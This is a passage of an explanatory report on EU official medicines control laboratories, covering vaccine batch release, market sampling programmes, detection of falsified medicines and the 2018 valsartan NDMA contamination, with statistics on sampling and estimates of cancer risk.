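| Spikevax (Moderna) | 6 January 2021 | 6 January 2021 | 6 January 2021 |
| Vaxzevria (AstraZeneca) | 29 January 2021 | 1 February 2021 | 1 February 2021 |
| Jcovden (Janssen) | 11 March 2021 | 8 April 2021 | 9 April 2021 |
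| Nuvaxovid (Novavax) | 20 December 2021 | 20 February 2022 | 21 February 2022 |
| Valneva's vaccine | 24 June 2022 | 12 August 2022 | 16 August 2022 |

The longest wait for a laboratory was four days, including a weekend. When release came weeks after authorisation, nearly all of the delay was before the company submitted its protocol. Receiving countries must have moved quickly too, because vaccination began before the end of 2020, less than seven working days after the first Comirnaty certificate.

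To work this fast, laboratories took over test methods before the manufacturers had finished validating them, so they had to deal with more late changes. Some specifications changed only hours before authorisation. Laboratories also spent money preparing for vaccines that might never reach the market. Staff worked seven days a week and put less essential work on hold. None of the required tests used animals, which saved time because animal tests usually take around 60 days and the alternatives take between a few hours and a week.

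In 2021 the laboratories released more than 1,600 batches of COVID-19 vaccine on top of about 3,600 batches of other vaccines, an increase of over 40%. More than half of the COVID-19 batches went to countries outside the EU and the wider European Economic Area.

The laboratories also found defects. One laboratory measured the potency of an early batch and found that it varied between vials, with some below the limit. After an investigation with the manufacturer, regulators had part of the batch rejected. The manufacturer improved its test procedure, and the new version became part of the marketing authorisation.

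Testing only a few vials can easily miss an uneven batch. If 10% of the vials in a batch are too weak, a laboratory that tests five random vials separately has a 41% chance of including at least one weak vial (1 − 0.9⁵). With 20 vials, the chance rises to 88%. Mixing the contents before testing could hide the problem, because the strong vials would make up for the weak ones. A second laboratory therefore helps partly by testing more vials, even if it uses the manufacturer's method.

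Milne and colleagues were describing their own organisations' work, but the dates in the table are specific enough to be convincing. It is harder to judge how much the testing achieved, because they say only that the laboratories rejected "a small number of batches". They don't name the vaccine with the uneven vials or say whether the manufacturer would have found the problem without the laboratories' tests.

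### Is it worth testing every batch?

Batch release is expensive and uses animals, and critics can fairly ask what it adds to the manufacturer's own tests. According to an analysis that 鄧 and 侯 describe, public laboratories used about 14% of the roughly 260,000 mice in the EU's 2022 figures for making and testing human medicines. That is around 36,000 mice, most of them used for batch release. But the laboratories reduced their use of mice by 15% between 2019 and 2023, and of guinea pigs by 46%.

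One objection is that manufacturers choose which laboratory tests their products. The common test lists limit what a company can gain from this choice, and the rule on withdrawals makes it hard to try a second laboratory after a bad result. But a laboratory might still hesitate to upset a regular customer, because laboratories depend on companies for methods and sometimes for reference materials, and some charge them fees.

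In at least one case, a laboratory refused a manufacturer's request to change its test method because it had already validated the method. Their results for a vaccine ingredient had differed for years, and an investigation had found that the way the laboratory's staff used their pipettes had a marked effect because the liquid was thick. One case proves little, so the network could also have a different laboratory retest a small random share of batches after they go on sale, which the law already permits. The retests would eventually show if one laboratory's certificates were less reliable than the others'.

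Another objection is that very few batches fail. For example, the German laboratory tests albumin, a blood protein used in infusions, for the impurity prekallikrein activator. The limit is 35 units per millilitre, and in about 480 batches released in 2024 the laboratory found no more than 2.1. It responded by changing its procedure to use a third to a half as much of the scarce reference standard, but it still tests every batch. With results so far below the limit, testing only some batches might be enough, provided the laboratory went back to testing all of them after any change in production.

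Supporters reply that one bad vaccine batch can contain millions of doses. Keitel adds that laboratories which see every batch can spot a trend and act before a product fails. The laboratories also keep their expertise, which they would need in the next emergency. Manufacturers may be more careful because they know someone will check, though this effect is hard to measure.

The network could settle part of this argument by publishing figures it already has. Each laboratory's annual report lists the batches it rejected, those the manufacturer withdrew and the reasons, but only members of the network, the EMA, the Commission and approved observers can read these reports. The laboratories evaluated 11,900 final batches in 2023, and the public cannot tell whether they stopped 2 of them or 200. The network is now collecting figures on how many doses it releases, partly to improve communication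 with the public, and will discuss them at its 2027 meeting. Yearly totals of rejected and withdrawn batches would be more useful for judging whether the work is worthwhile.

Critics can also point out that countries outside Europe may test less. The WHO recommends independent release of every vaccine batch, but a national authority can meet the minimum by reviewing the manufacturer's protocol or relying on another authority's evaluation. Many countries outside Europe rely on European certificates. During the pandemic, COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, strongly encouraged countries to accept existing certificates rather than retest the batches. Countries that rely on European certificates can test less because European laboratories do the testing. If every authority had only read the manufacturer's documents, none would have found the uneven vials unless the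 manufacturer had reported them.

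## Sampling medicines that are already on the market

Manufacturers can sell most medicines without a public laboratory testing each batch first. OMCLs later test samples of these products from the market, and they share the work through two schemes. The CAP programme covers centrally authorised products, apart from the vaccines and blood products that already go through batch release. A voluntary scheme covers medicines that several countries have authorised together.

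Nationally authorised medicines, mainly generics, make up 90% of those entering the EU market, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). The CAP programme covers far fewer products, but they include most new biological medicines.

### From the list of products to the follow-up

At first, the programme included each product three years after its authorisation. The number of authorised products kept growing while the programme's resources stayed about the same, so since 2009 the EMA has chosen products by risk. The EMA is more likely to choose a medicine if a small change in dose could harm the patient, if it breaks down easily or is hard to make, or if many people take it. The EMA also considers inspection findings and earlier results for similar products. Of the 58 products in the 2017 programme, 14 had been included before.

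A typical year's list has 50 to 60 products, according to EMA's *Sampling and testing*. EMA's *Sampling and testing of CAPs* (2025) explains that the agency's scientific committees must adopt the list by July of the year before testing, and that the EMA and the EDQM sign an agreement before October. This schedule is too slow for an urgent problem, but the EMA can also ask for tests when it suspects a defect.

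Two assessors from national agencies, called the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, lead the evaluation of a medicine before its authorisation. They later recommend which tests the OMCLs should run, because they have read the company's file and know which properties are most critical. They can also request a laboratory test during the evaluation. By 2017 the laboratories had tested more than 4,700 parameters (single properties such as drug content or pH), or about seven per product. Most concerned strength, purity or physical characteristics.

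The EDQM usually picks three countries to sample each product, taking into account their climates, the product's sales and each country's share of the work. Climate matters because heat and humidity can damage a medicine. Inspectors in each country take all their packs from one batch, so the laboratories normally test three batches of each product. Medicines for rare diseases may have fewer batches to sample. The inspector leaves a voucher, and the company replaces the packs.

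Inspectors are supposed to sample as close to the patient as possible, preferably in a pharmacy. But most samples come from wholesalers or company warehouses, partly because a pharmacy may not have as many packs as the laboratories need. Testing these samples cannot detect damage that happens later, such as in a hot delivery van or a badly run storeroom.

The company supplies its test methods, its reference materials and a control sample from a single batch, which every laboratory involved can test. If the control gives a normal result and a market sample gives a low one, the market batch is probably at fault, whereas two low results suggest a problem with the method or the laboratory. The OMCL doesn't have to validate the company's method again, but it must document a successful method transfer, showing that it can run the method correctly in its own laboratory.

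This cooperation saves a lot of time but makes the testing less of a surprise. The EMA asks for the documents in the year before testing, so a company could take extra care with the batches it makes after the request, although it cannot choose which packs the inspectors collect.

OMCLs have 40 working days to test a chemical product and 65 to test a biological one, though the EDQM can extend these deadlines if problems arise. The EDQM then writes a report for each product. The EMA sends the report to the company and to the assessors, who advise on what to do next. Usually the company clarifies or corrects its test method, but a serious finding can lead to an inspection or a recall.

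### What the second laboratory costs

Most biological products go to two laboratories because their results vary more. EDQM's *CAP Sampling & Testing Programme* lists 21 chemical and 17 biological medicines for people in the 2023 programme. Two of the biologicals were insulins, which need only one laboratory. The other 15 therefore needed 30 laboratory assignments, compared with 21 for all the chemical medicines. If each product had gone to one laboratory, the network could have tested up to 15 more biologicals.

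The second laboratory checks the first one's measurements but adds no new batches, so it doesn't make the network more likely to sample a defective one. It would be cheaper to use one laboratory and call in another only when a result fails or comes close to a limit. That would catch most false alarms but not a defective product that the first laboratory wrongly passed, so the network would still need to send a random selection of passing products to a second laboratory.

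The EMA planned to cover more biologicals from 2019. The regular programme covered 17 in 2023, still within the old range of 15 to 20, although the network also finished separate projects that year on biosimilars of two biological medicines, etanercept and rituximab.

### What the CAP programme has found

The programme tested more than 700 products between 1998 and 2017. The EMA gives the share of tested parameters that raised a technical, scientific or regulatory issue:

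| Type of product | Parameters with an issue |
|---|---|
| Human chemical | 9% |
| Veterinary chemical | 9% |
| Human biological | 18% |
| Veterinary immunological (such as animal vaccines) | 25% |

An issue rarely means the medicine is bad. It may be an unclear instruction in the company's method, and the EMA attributes the high figure for veterinary medicines partly to less detailed written procedures. Biological products have more issues than chemical ones because they are more complex and the tests are more sensitive.

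These percentages look low partly because they count parameters instead of products. In 2012, 16 of the 33 human medicines tested had deficiencies, according to BioPharm International's *EU Steps Up Inspection Efforts*. The two sets of figures are compatible. If a product has seven parameters and each has a 9% chance of raising an issue, the chance of at least one issue is 1 − 0.91⁷, or 48%, the same as the 2012 share. The match is closer than such a simple calculation should give, since ten of the 33 medicines were biologicals and a faulty method may affect several parameters at once.

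A faulty test method can matter even when the medicine passes. The Danish Medicines Agency reports that in 2025 inspectors asked the Danish laboratory to check two products from one manufacturer. Both met their specifications, but for one of them the reference standard would not fully dissolve in the amount of solvent given in the approved method. The company had validated the method with the standard only partly dissolved. Its own laboratory had since doubled the solvent without telling the authorities.

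An error like this can hide a weak product. If 5% of the standard stays undissolved, the standard gives too small a signal, and a tablet with 95% of its labelled dose appears to contain 100%. A regulator could not detect the error from the company's results.

Only four findings from the CAP programme had led to recall procedures by 2017:

| Year | Product | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Somatropin (growth hormone) injection | Appearance |
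| 2009 | A veterinary antibiotic | Total impurities |
| 2017 | A zoledronic acid generic | An unknown impurity |
| 2017 | A meloxicam generic | pH |

Both 2017 cases came from the programme's separate campaigns on generics. Generics made up about 8% of the products tested over the whole period but accounted for half the recalls. Two cases are too few to prove much, but testing many versions of a medicine side by side may make an odd one easier to spot.

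In the 2023 programmes, the most recent for which the EDQM gives overall results, the laboratories had found one product with an out-of-specification result by the end of the year. A few other products had regulatory or technical problems.

Denmark's figures are more recent but cover only one country. Its laboratory called in 229 finished products in 2025. None failed a laboratory analysis, but 62% of the controls had a negative outcome, mostly because of problems with labels and, less often, documents. Denmark also sampled eight packs from parallel distributors, companies that buy a medicine in one EU country and sell it in another. Two products from the same distributor had seals that could be removed without leaving a trace.

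### The impurity in zoledronic acid

In 2017 the German and Portuguese laboratories tested the centrally authorised generics of zoledronic acid, an infusion that slows bone loss. One contained too much of an unidentified impurity. The specification limited unknown impurities as well as known ones, so the product could fail before anyone identified the substance.

The EMA opened a quality defect procedure, and the manufacturing site was then found to be breaking the rules of Good Manufacturing Practice, with confirmed cross-contamination (material from one product getting into another). The breaches affected several products, so one laboratory result helped protect patients who had never taken zoledronic acid.

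Someone had to inspect the factory to find the extent of the problem, because testing more zoledronic acid would not have revealed it. But neither the company's release tests nor earlier inspections had kept the product off the market. The EMA did not name the factory or say how long the contamination had lasted, so it is hard to judge how many patients received a contaminated medicine before the test.

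### Medicines that several countries authorise together

Under the mutual recognition procedure, a company that wants to sell a generic in ten countries can ask nine of them to recognise an authorisation that the tenth has already granted. If no country has authorised the product yet, the company can apply to all ten at once through the decentralised procedure. In both cases the countries approve the same file, so one OMCL's test can be useful to all of them.

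OMCLs have voluntarily shared the testing of these medicines since the early 2000s. The laboratories include them in their national programmes, and since 2007 they have coordinated plans, samples and results through a common database. Before testing a generic blood pressure tablet, for example, a laboratory can check whether another has already tested it. If the existing result is recent enough, the laboratory can test a different product instead.

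By the end of 2023 the database held more than 17,800 records from 37 laboratories. A country that tests one product gains access to results for nine others on average, according to EDQM's *MRP/DCP Post-Marketing Surveillance Scheme*. Since March 2020 the database has also included risk assessments that recommend tests, so a laboratory in one country can use the advice of an assessor in another. It held about 2,200 of these assessments by the end of 2023.

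The scheme had about 1,300 projects in 2023, roughly 25 times the number of products in a typical year's CAP programme. About 44 projects (3.4%) had an out-of-specification result, and the laboratories found regulatory issues in another 0.5%.

The results give no good reason to think that the failure rate for these medicines differs from the rate for centrally authorised ones. The regular CAP programme scheduled 44 medicines in 2023. At a failure rate of 3.4%, we would expect one or two failures, and the laboratories found one.

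The database prevents duplication only if laboratories enter their plans early and others look them up. Countries also remain free to test what they consider most important, so common medicines may be tested more often than obscure ones. Drugs for high cholesterol and high blood pressure were among those tested most often in 2023. Because so many people take these drugs, this may benefit patients more than equal coverage would, but a planner should check which products nobody has tested. Outsiders cannot do this check because only OMCLs and health authorities have access to the database.

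### What three batches can and cannot show

Suppose a share *p* of a product's batches is defective and inspectors pick *n* batches at random. If the tests always recognise a defective batch, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 5% of batches defective and three batches tested, this is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The laboratories would miss the problem six times out of seven. Ten times as many batches would help a great deal, though not when defects are rare:

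| Defective batches | Chance with 3 batches | Chance with 30 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 79% |
| 20% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The laboratories would need to test 59 batches of a product to have a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 5% of its batches. That would use more than a third of a typical year's samples.

Three batches are enough, however, to find a fault that affects every batch, such as a tablet that always breaks down before its expiry date, or to show that the company's method doesn't work as written. This fits the programme's record of many problems with methods and few recalls. Sampling is much worse at finding occasional production accidents, which the company's own tests on every batch are more likely to catch.

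A whole year's programme shows more about how common defects are than the tests on any one product. In 2023 the 44 medicines in the regular programme would have provided about 130 batches. If 5% of those batches had been defective, the laboratories should have found six or seven. Only one product had failed by the end of the year, which suggests a lower rate, although some tests may still have been under way and the result covers only the properties the laboratories measured. The EMA also selects products by risk, so if the selection works well, the defect rate across the whole market should be lower than the rate among tested products.

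### Who finds the defects?

Companies must report quality defects in their products to the authorities. For centrally authorised medicines, the EMA received 553 notifications of suspected defects in 2025, the most in recent years. It confirmed 167 defects, and companies recalled batches of 11 products, according to the EMA's *Inspections and compliance*.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
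| Confirmed defects | 164 | 185 | 188 | 221 | 167 |
| Recalls | 10 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Recalls for a life-threatening or serious risk (Class 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The EMA does not publish how many of these defects were found by official testing and how many were reported by companies, but official testing probably accounts for very few. The CAP programme had found one out-of-specification product by the end of 2023, a year with 188 confirmed defects. Even if that product was among them, it would be about half a percent of the total. The programme led to four recall procedures in 20 years, while companies recalled 50 products in the five years from 2021. Batch release and national testing may have added some cases.

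Inspections do not seem to explain the recalls either. In 2025 European authorities issued 17 statements that a factory did not comply with Good Manufacturing Practice. Only one concerned centrally authorised products, and it did not lead to a recall. The authorities therefore probably learn of most defects from the companies, which test every batch and hear from customers across the market.

Some reports also come from the people who use the medicines, and these can reveal faults that routine chemical tests would miss. In 2025 Danish health workers complained that glass ampoules crumbled when opened, and one worker had suffered a minor cut. The Danish laboratory also found the ampoules hard to open and advised the company to explain to users how to open them.

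The small number of defects found by OMCLs is a poor measure of their value. Many recalls involve a missing batch number or a damaged container, which companies can find themselves and have a legal duty to report. Independent testing matters most when a company has missed a defect or kept quiet about it, as the zoledronic acid case suggests. The EMA could show how often this happens by recording in its yearly table who first found each confirmed defect and whether the company already knew.

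## Testing for what no specification mentions: falsified medicines and the valsartan contamination

A laboratory that tests a medicine against its specification looks for the hazards that were anticipated when the specification was written. If the specification lists tests for drug content, water and ten related impurities, a tablet can pass every test and still contain a dangerous eleventh substance. Many specifications also limit unknown impurities, and a zoledronic acid generic failed such a limit in 2017. But that limit helps only if the listed test can detect the unknown substance and enough of it is present.

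Falsified medicines are the easier version of this problem for OMCLs. Their makers lie about what the product is or where it comes from, but the unknown substance is often the main ingredient, so an analyst has plenty of it to examine. The contamination of valsartan, a blood pressure medicine, was much harder to detect because the contaminant, a probable carcinogen, was present only in traces. Some batches contained it for about six years before anyone told the authorities.

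### How a laboratory identifies an unknown product

Suppose a customs officer sends a laboratory a capsule from a suspicious parcel. Nobody knows what it should contain, so there is no specification to test it against. If the capsule is labelled as an authorised medicine, the analyst can compare the printing, batch number and seals with those on a genuine pack. A quick infrared scan may then indicate the main ingredient.

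For a firmer answer, the analyst dissolves some of the powder and separates its ingredients on a liquid chromatography column. As each ingredient leaves the column, a mass spectrometer gives its molecules an electric charge, measures their mass and breaks them into fragments. Software compares the fragments with a library of known substances. A match is strong evidence but not conclusive, because two substances can have the same mass and similar fragments. To confirm it, the analyst runs a reference standard of the suspected substance and checks that it leaves the column at the same time as the ingredient and breaks up in the same way.

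A library may have no match if someone has slightly altered a known drug. Sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, has a molecular mass of about 474. Homosildenafil, an unauthorised variant, has a mass of about 488, and the extra 14 is the mass of one carbon and two hydrogen atoms. Even without a library entry, the analyst can see that several fragments match those of sildenafil and can work out which part of the molecule has changed.

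A falsifier may also use the right drug in the right amount, and a content test would not detect the falsification. OMCLs have therefore studied chemical "fingerprints" of active ingredients, such as the pattern of trace impurities left by a particular factory. EDQM reports that in 2023 they published a study that grouped samples of tadalafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, after similar work on sildenafil and the stomach medicine omeprazole. An analyst can use such data to judge whether an ingredient resembles the one from the authorised source.

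Fake weight-loss injections call for the same kind of comparison. Ozempic, a diabetes injection that many people use to lose weight, contains semaglutide, which has a molecular mass of about 4,114. If a pen contained insulin instead, the mass spectrometer would show about 5,808, and the user's blood sugar could drop dangerously. In December 2023, after concerns that falsified batches had entered the market, the OMCL in Karlsruhe, Germany, tested suspected batches and confirmed they were fake.

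Laboratories can practise identifying substances through the EDQM's programme on suspicious unknown products. In 2023, 29 OMCLs, more than two-fifths of the network, tried to identify the substance in a blind sample. The EDQM does not report how many succeeded, but a country deciding where to send a suspect product would find that figure more useful than the number of participants.

Fourteen OMCLs also contributed more than 300 results to a study of illegal performance enhancers, which the EDQM completed in 2023. They most often found ibutamoren (which stimulates the release of growth hormone), ostarine (which imitates some effects of testosterone) and cardarine (which alters metabolism). The study cannot show how common these drugs are, because the laboratories tested products already under suspicion. But a laboratory that has never seen ibutamoren now knows to add it to its library and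 buy a reference standard. The EDQM then started a study of nootropics, which people take to improve memory or concentration, and planned another on illegal antibiotics.

These methods work well when a capsule contains several milligrams of the unknown drug, but the contaminated valsartan tablets contained only a few micrograms of the impurity.

### How NDMA got into valsartan

The contaminant was N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), one of the nitrosamines. It causes cancer in several animal species. EMA's *Assessment report* (2019) traces it to the way manufacturers made valsartan's active ingredient:

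1. The manufacturer uses an azide, a highly reactive nitrogen compound, to build a ring of one carbon and four nitrogen atoms into the molecule.
2. Some azide is left over, and the manufacturer destroys it with sodium nitrite and acid.
3. The solvent, dimethylformamide, partly breaks down into dimethylamine, or already contains some.
4. The dimethylamine reacts with the nitrite and acid to form NDMA.

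Manufacturers of several medicines in this class, known as sartans, formed the ring in the last step of making the ingredient. *The EU Response to the Presence of Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicines* (Ruepp, Frötschl and colleagues, 2021) links this timing to the high levels of nitrosamines. Makers of candesartan, another sartan, often formed the ring earlier, so later purification could remove the contaminant.

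Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that supplied valsartan to makers of medicines for Europe, had changed its process in 2012. Returning to the earlier process would not have solved the problem. EDQM's *Update on detection of nitrosamines in valsartan and validated testing method* (2018) reported that valsartan from the earlier process contained a related carcinogen, NDEA. According to the EMA, NDEA can form in much the same way if the manufacturer uses triethylamine.

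NDMA averaged about 60 parts per million (ppm) in Huahai's valsartan and reached 240 ppm in the worst batch. Patients could have taken valsartan containing NDMA from July 2012 to July 2018. Some batches made from 2011 onwards contained NDEA.

EU authorities learned of the NDMA in June 2018. According to the EMA's 2019 assessment, Huahai detected it, whereas the EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) describes a report from the manufacturer of a valsartan medicine. Both accounts could be true if Huahai had told its customers. Either way, industry discovered the contamination, not a public laboratory.

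### Why the purity test did not reveal it

Wierer (2019), in *Supply Chain Management and Surveillance*, contrasts the usual impurity, at 500 to 1,000 ppm, with a nitrosamine at 0.03 ppm. Even Huahai's worst batch contained less than 250 ppm of nitrosamine, half the bottom of the usual range.

The standard test conditions were also poorly suited to detecting NDMA. Masada, Tsuji and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid and efficient high-performance liquid chromatography analysis of N-nitrosodimethylamine impurity in valsartan*, tried a slightly modified version of the Japanese Pharmacopoeia's content test at Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences. Valsartan left the column after about 11 minutes. NDMA came out after only 2.5 minutes, together with everything else the column does not hold back, so its peak was difficult to identify. They add that the Japanese, US and European pharmacopoeias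 had never mentioned a need to test valsartan for NDMA.

*Development and Validation of four Nitrosamine Impurities Determination Method in Medicines* (Khorolskiy, Ramenskaya and colleagues, 2021) argues that routine methods are not sensitive or selective enough for nitrosamines. That is true at the levels regulators now require, but Huahai's valsartan contained far more. Knowing what to look for, Masada and colleagues changed the column and the liquid flowing through it and measured NDMA with an ordinary ultraviolet detector. Their method could detect 0.17 ppm in the active ingredient, about 1/350 of the average level in Huahai's. A laboratory with common equipment could probably have found the NDMA in 2012 if asked to look for it.

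Any OMCL that tested the contaminated valsartan against its specification before June 2018 would probably have passed it.

### Eleven weeks from alarm to published methods

The EMA's two reports and a series of EDQM notices, including EDQM (2018) on the first alert and EDQM (2018) on the review of manufacturers' files, give these dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | EU authorities learn of NDMA in valsartan |
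| 5 July | The European Commission starts an EU review of valsartan medicines, and OMCLs begin work at about the same time |
| 27 July | The EDQM announces that it is taking part in a Europe-wide alert, which the EMA triggered that month |
| 28 August | The EDQM has reviewed the manufacturing files for valsartan and similar ingredients and contacted the companies most at risk |
| 14 September | The EDQM announces the NDEA finding |
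| 21 September | The EDQM publishes the first three OMCL test methods |
| September | The EMA extends the review to four other sartans |
| 31 January 2019 | The EDQM has suspended 11 certificates for sartan ingredients |
| 3 April 2019 | The EDQM announces the first OMCL method for another nitrosamine, NMBA, in losartan |

The certificates in the table confirm that a manufacturer's ingredient can meet the Pharmacopoeia's standard. Medicine makers can cite one instead of submitting full details of how the ingredient is made. By the end of January 2019, EDQM had suspended certificates for seven sources of valsartan, two of irbesartan and two of losartan. It later restored three certificates after the manufacturers corrected their processes.

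OMCLs in Galway, Montpellier and Karlsruhe wrote the first three methods, according to EDQM's *OMCLs release three methods for determination of NDMA in sartans* (2018). Laboratories in Bavaria and Switzerland added others. The Galway team heated the sample in a closed vial and analysed the vapour, because NDMA evaporates easily and valsartan does not. The Montpellier team used ultraviolet detection, and the Karlsruhe team used liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry. Because the methods differed, laboratories with different equipment could start testing, and an error in one technique was less likely to affect all the results.

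A table by the consultancy ProPharma Group gives the lowest levels that some of these methods can measure:

| Laboratory | Technique | Lowest level of NDMA in valsartan |
|---|---|---|
| Galway | Gas chromatography of vapour, mass spectrometry | 0.04 ppm |
| Montpellier | Liquid chromatography, ultraviolet detection | 0.04 ppm |
| Karlsruhe | Liquid chromatography, mass spectrometry | 0.1 ppm |
| Bavaria | Liquid chromatography, mass spectrometry | 0.24 ppm |

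These figures are not strictly comparable, because Galway's is the lowest level at which its method can detect NDMA, while some of the others may be the slightly higher level at which a method can measure the amount reliably. All four are below 0.3 ppm, the first limit the EMA calculated for NDMA in valsartan. From the network's data, the EMA concluded that laboratories could reliably measure as little as 0.03 ppm, and in 2019 it made this the long-term target for manufacturers.

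The EMA also asked companies to use one of the first three OMCL methods if possible, so that it could compare their results. OMCLs could not do the companies' testing because they work only for public authorities, as EDQM's *Nitrosamine testing activities of the OMCL Network* explains.

### What thirteen laboratories found

The EDQM coordinated a group of 13 OMCLs, obtained contaminated material so they could validate their methods, and developed a common format for sharing sampling plans and results. It also agreed a risk-based sampling plan with the EMA, national authorities and inspectors. Some samples came from products that companies had already recalled, because the authorities wanted to confirm how much NDMA patients had taken. Others came from the market or from factory inspections.

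Wierer reports that the laboratories were short of capacity, suitable instruments, validated methods and reference standards, and that it was hard to find out which factory had made the active ingredient in a given batch of tablets. The authorities therefore could not simply pick the riskiest packs from pharmacy shelves.

By November 2019 the group had tested 2,000 finished products for NDMA and 1,007 for NDEA:

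| Medicine | Tested for NDMA | Failed | Tested for NDEA | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valsartan | 612 | 253 | 246 | 36 |
| Losartan | 312 | 0 | 188 | 2 |
| Olmesartan | 313 | 0 | 194 | 0 |
| Candesartan | 434 | 0 | 204 | 0 |
| Irbesartan | 260 | 0 | 175 | 29 |
| Telmisartan | 69 | 0 | not listed | not listed |

The laboratories also ran 249 tests for NDMA and 637 for NDEA on active ingredients. That brings the total to nearly 3,900 results, or about 300 per laboratory, although many samples may be counted twice because laboratories tested them for both substances.

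The samples included recalled products, so the 41% failure rate for NDMA in valsartan does not represent the market as a whole. One ingredient manufacturer accounted for 240 of the 253 failures. The clean results were also useful, because the recalls had already caused critical shortages and doctors needed to know which sartans they could still prescribe.

Public testing also filled gaps in the companies' data. Thirty-four companies with valsartan medicines answered the EMA, but only 11 supplied measurements of NDMA in their finished products. Some ingredient makers argued that their process could not produce nitrosamines, but few of them supported this with test results. Most makers of irbesartan's active ingredient told the EMA that any nitrosamines in it were below the safety limit or undetectable. When the OMCLs tested finished irbesartan products, 29 of 175 failed for NDEA, and 28 of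 those contained active ingredient from the same manufacturer.

### The official estimate of added cancer risk

The EMA started from the daily dose of NDMA that gives tumours to half of a group of rats over their lifetime, 0.096 mg per kilogram of body weight. It assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, so a dose 50,000 times smaller would cause one extra cancer in 100,000 people. For a person weighing 50 kg, the acceptable daily intake is

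0.096 mg × 50 ÷ 50,000 = 96 nanograms

A nanogram is a billionth of a gram. In the maximum daily dose of valsartan, 320 mg, this amount is equivalent to 0.3 ppm.

To estimate the harm already done, the EMA imagined a patient who had taken 320 mg a day for the full six years. It used the highest average that any company had found in its tablets, 75.4 ppm, which gives 24.1 micrograms of NDMA a day. It also assumed that only the total dose matters, however long the patient takes to swallow it:

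| | Daily NDMA | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable over 70 years | 0.096 micrograms | 25,550 | 2,453 micrograms |
| Worst-case patient | 24.1 micrograms | 2,190 | 52,779 micrograms |

The patient's total is 21.5 times the acceptable total, so the estimated risk is 21.5 extra cancers per 100,000 people, or roughly 1 in 5,000. If the patient also took NDEA for four years, the estimate rises to 29.5 per 100,000, or about 1 in 3,400. By the same calculation, taking 80 mg a day of equally contaminated valsartan for three years would add a risk from NDMA of 2.7 per 100,000.

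The EMA considers the method cautious, and another calculation from the same kind of animal data gave 10 to 14 per 100,000 for NDMA. But nobody can measure such small risks in an experiment. Ruepp and colleagues also report doubts about counting only the total dose, because a large amount over a short time might overwhelm the body's ability to repair its DNA. In that case, a few years of heavy exposure could be more harmful than calculated.

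### From sartans to every medicine

In September 2019 the EMA began reviewing ranitidine, a widely used medicine for stomach acid, after reports that it contained NDMA. This time the likely cause was the drug itself, which seems to break down into NDMA during storage. A batch could therefore meet a limit at release and exceed it a year later. The EU suspended all ranitidine medicines in 2020.

The laboratories also had to adapt their methods. Pratiwi, Shalima and Hasanah (2026) point out in *Recent Analytical Methods for N-Nitrosamine Analysis as Impurities in Drug Substances* that the high temperatures of gas chromatography damage ranitidine. A laboratory that used this method without adjusting it might create some of the NDMA it was trying to measure.

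The authorities published a report on the lessons of the sartan case in June 2020. Its recommendations covered prevention, incident handling, market surveillance, communication and international cooperation. An October 2020 plan listed 40 of these recommendations, with a responsible body and a timetable for each, according to GMP-Verlag's *EMA: Implementation plan to reduce nitrosamine impurities*. The EMA reports that the authorities had dealt with most of them by April 2025.

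The European Pharmacopoeia's general chapter on nitrosamines now gives laboratories a choice of procedures for different instruments. EDQM's *N-nitrosamine contamination in brief* lists seven reference standards for use with the chapter, including NDMA, NDEA and NMBA. The chapter covers active ingredients, but nitrosamines can also form in the finished tablet, for example from traces of nitrite in the fillers. In November 2020 the EMA moved its limits for sartans from the active ingredient to the finished product.

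Many of the nitrosamines that companies now report form from the drug molecule itself, so they differ from drug to drug. The EMA cites an estimate that about 40% of marketed products may be at risk. A single Pharmacopoeia method cannot cover all these nitrosamines, and in March 2024 the EDQM published the first OMCL methods for individual cases. The Bavarian laboratory has written methods for ramipril and fluoxetine, among others, and the Swiss laboratory has written methods for sertraline, duloxetine and hydrochlorothiazide.

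Regulators also needed limits for substances that nobody had tested in animals. Since July 2023 they have sorted new nitrosamines into five categories by chemical structure, with daily limits from 18 to 1,500 nanograms. They had published more than 170 limits by July 2025.

When a company finds too much of a nitrosamine in a product, regulators may allow a higher temporary limit while the company fixes it, normally for up to three years after they set the permanent limit. In June 2025 an oversight group of European regulators recommended deciding case by case whether a company could have longer (EMA, 2025). The guidance on these temporary limits changed again that October, as GMP Compliance's *EMA/CMDh: Nitrosamines Q&A Document updated again* reports. The permanent limit for NDMA was still 96 nanograms a day in the list that Pratiwi and colleagues published in October 2026. Regulators aim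 to finish a global guideline in May 2028.

### Whose job was it to find NDMA?

The network showed good surge capacity in the valsartan case once its laboratories knew what to look for. They published three working methods 11 weeks after the EU review began, far less time than an OMCL normally needs to prepare for a new vaccine, though a chemical test is usually simpler. But the network depended on a few members, since only five of its almost 70 laboratories wrote the sartan methods and 13 did the testing.

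That was enough for one class of medicines but not for the whole market. To check every chemical medicine, the authorities required each company from September 2019 to assess its products, test those at risk and correct any problem. The companies struggled to develop sensitive enough methods, and the EMA extended the final deadline for chemical medicines to October 2023.

The network did nothing to discover the hazard, but this was arguably never its job. Companies are legally responsible for the quality of their medicines, and they know most about how they make them. After the alarm, inspectors found that the ingredient manufacturers did not understand their own processes well enough and had not properly followed up complaints and unusual results. Assessors were the next line of defence. Unlike analysts testing tablets, they see a description of the manufacturing process before they approve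 a product.

The assessors could probably have spotted the risk sooner. The EMA's explanation of how nitrosamines form cites a chemistry paper from 1967. The EDQM had held files on valsartan and similar ingredients for years, and after the alarm it needed only about two months to review them for signs of risk. But the risk was harder to spot than it seems in hindsight, because chemists can imagine many side reactions and companies did not have to declare some sources of contamination, such as solvents that a factory had recovered and reused.

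Still, if a company overlooks an impurity and the assessor relies on the company's account, nobody writes a test for it and the OMCL has no reason to look. A network could guard against this by reserving a small part of its capacity for tests outside the specification. If OMCLs ran such tests in 2% of the roughly 1,300 projects in their shared programme, they would cover about 26 products a year.

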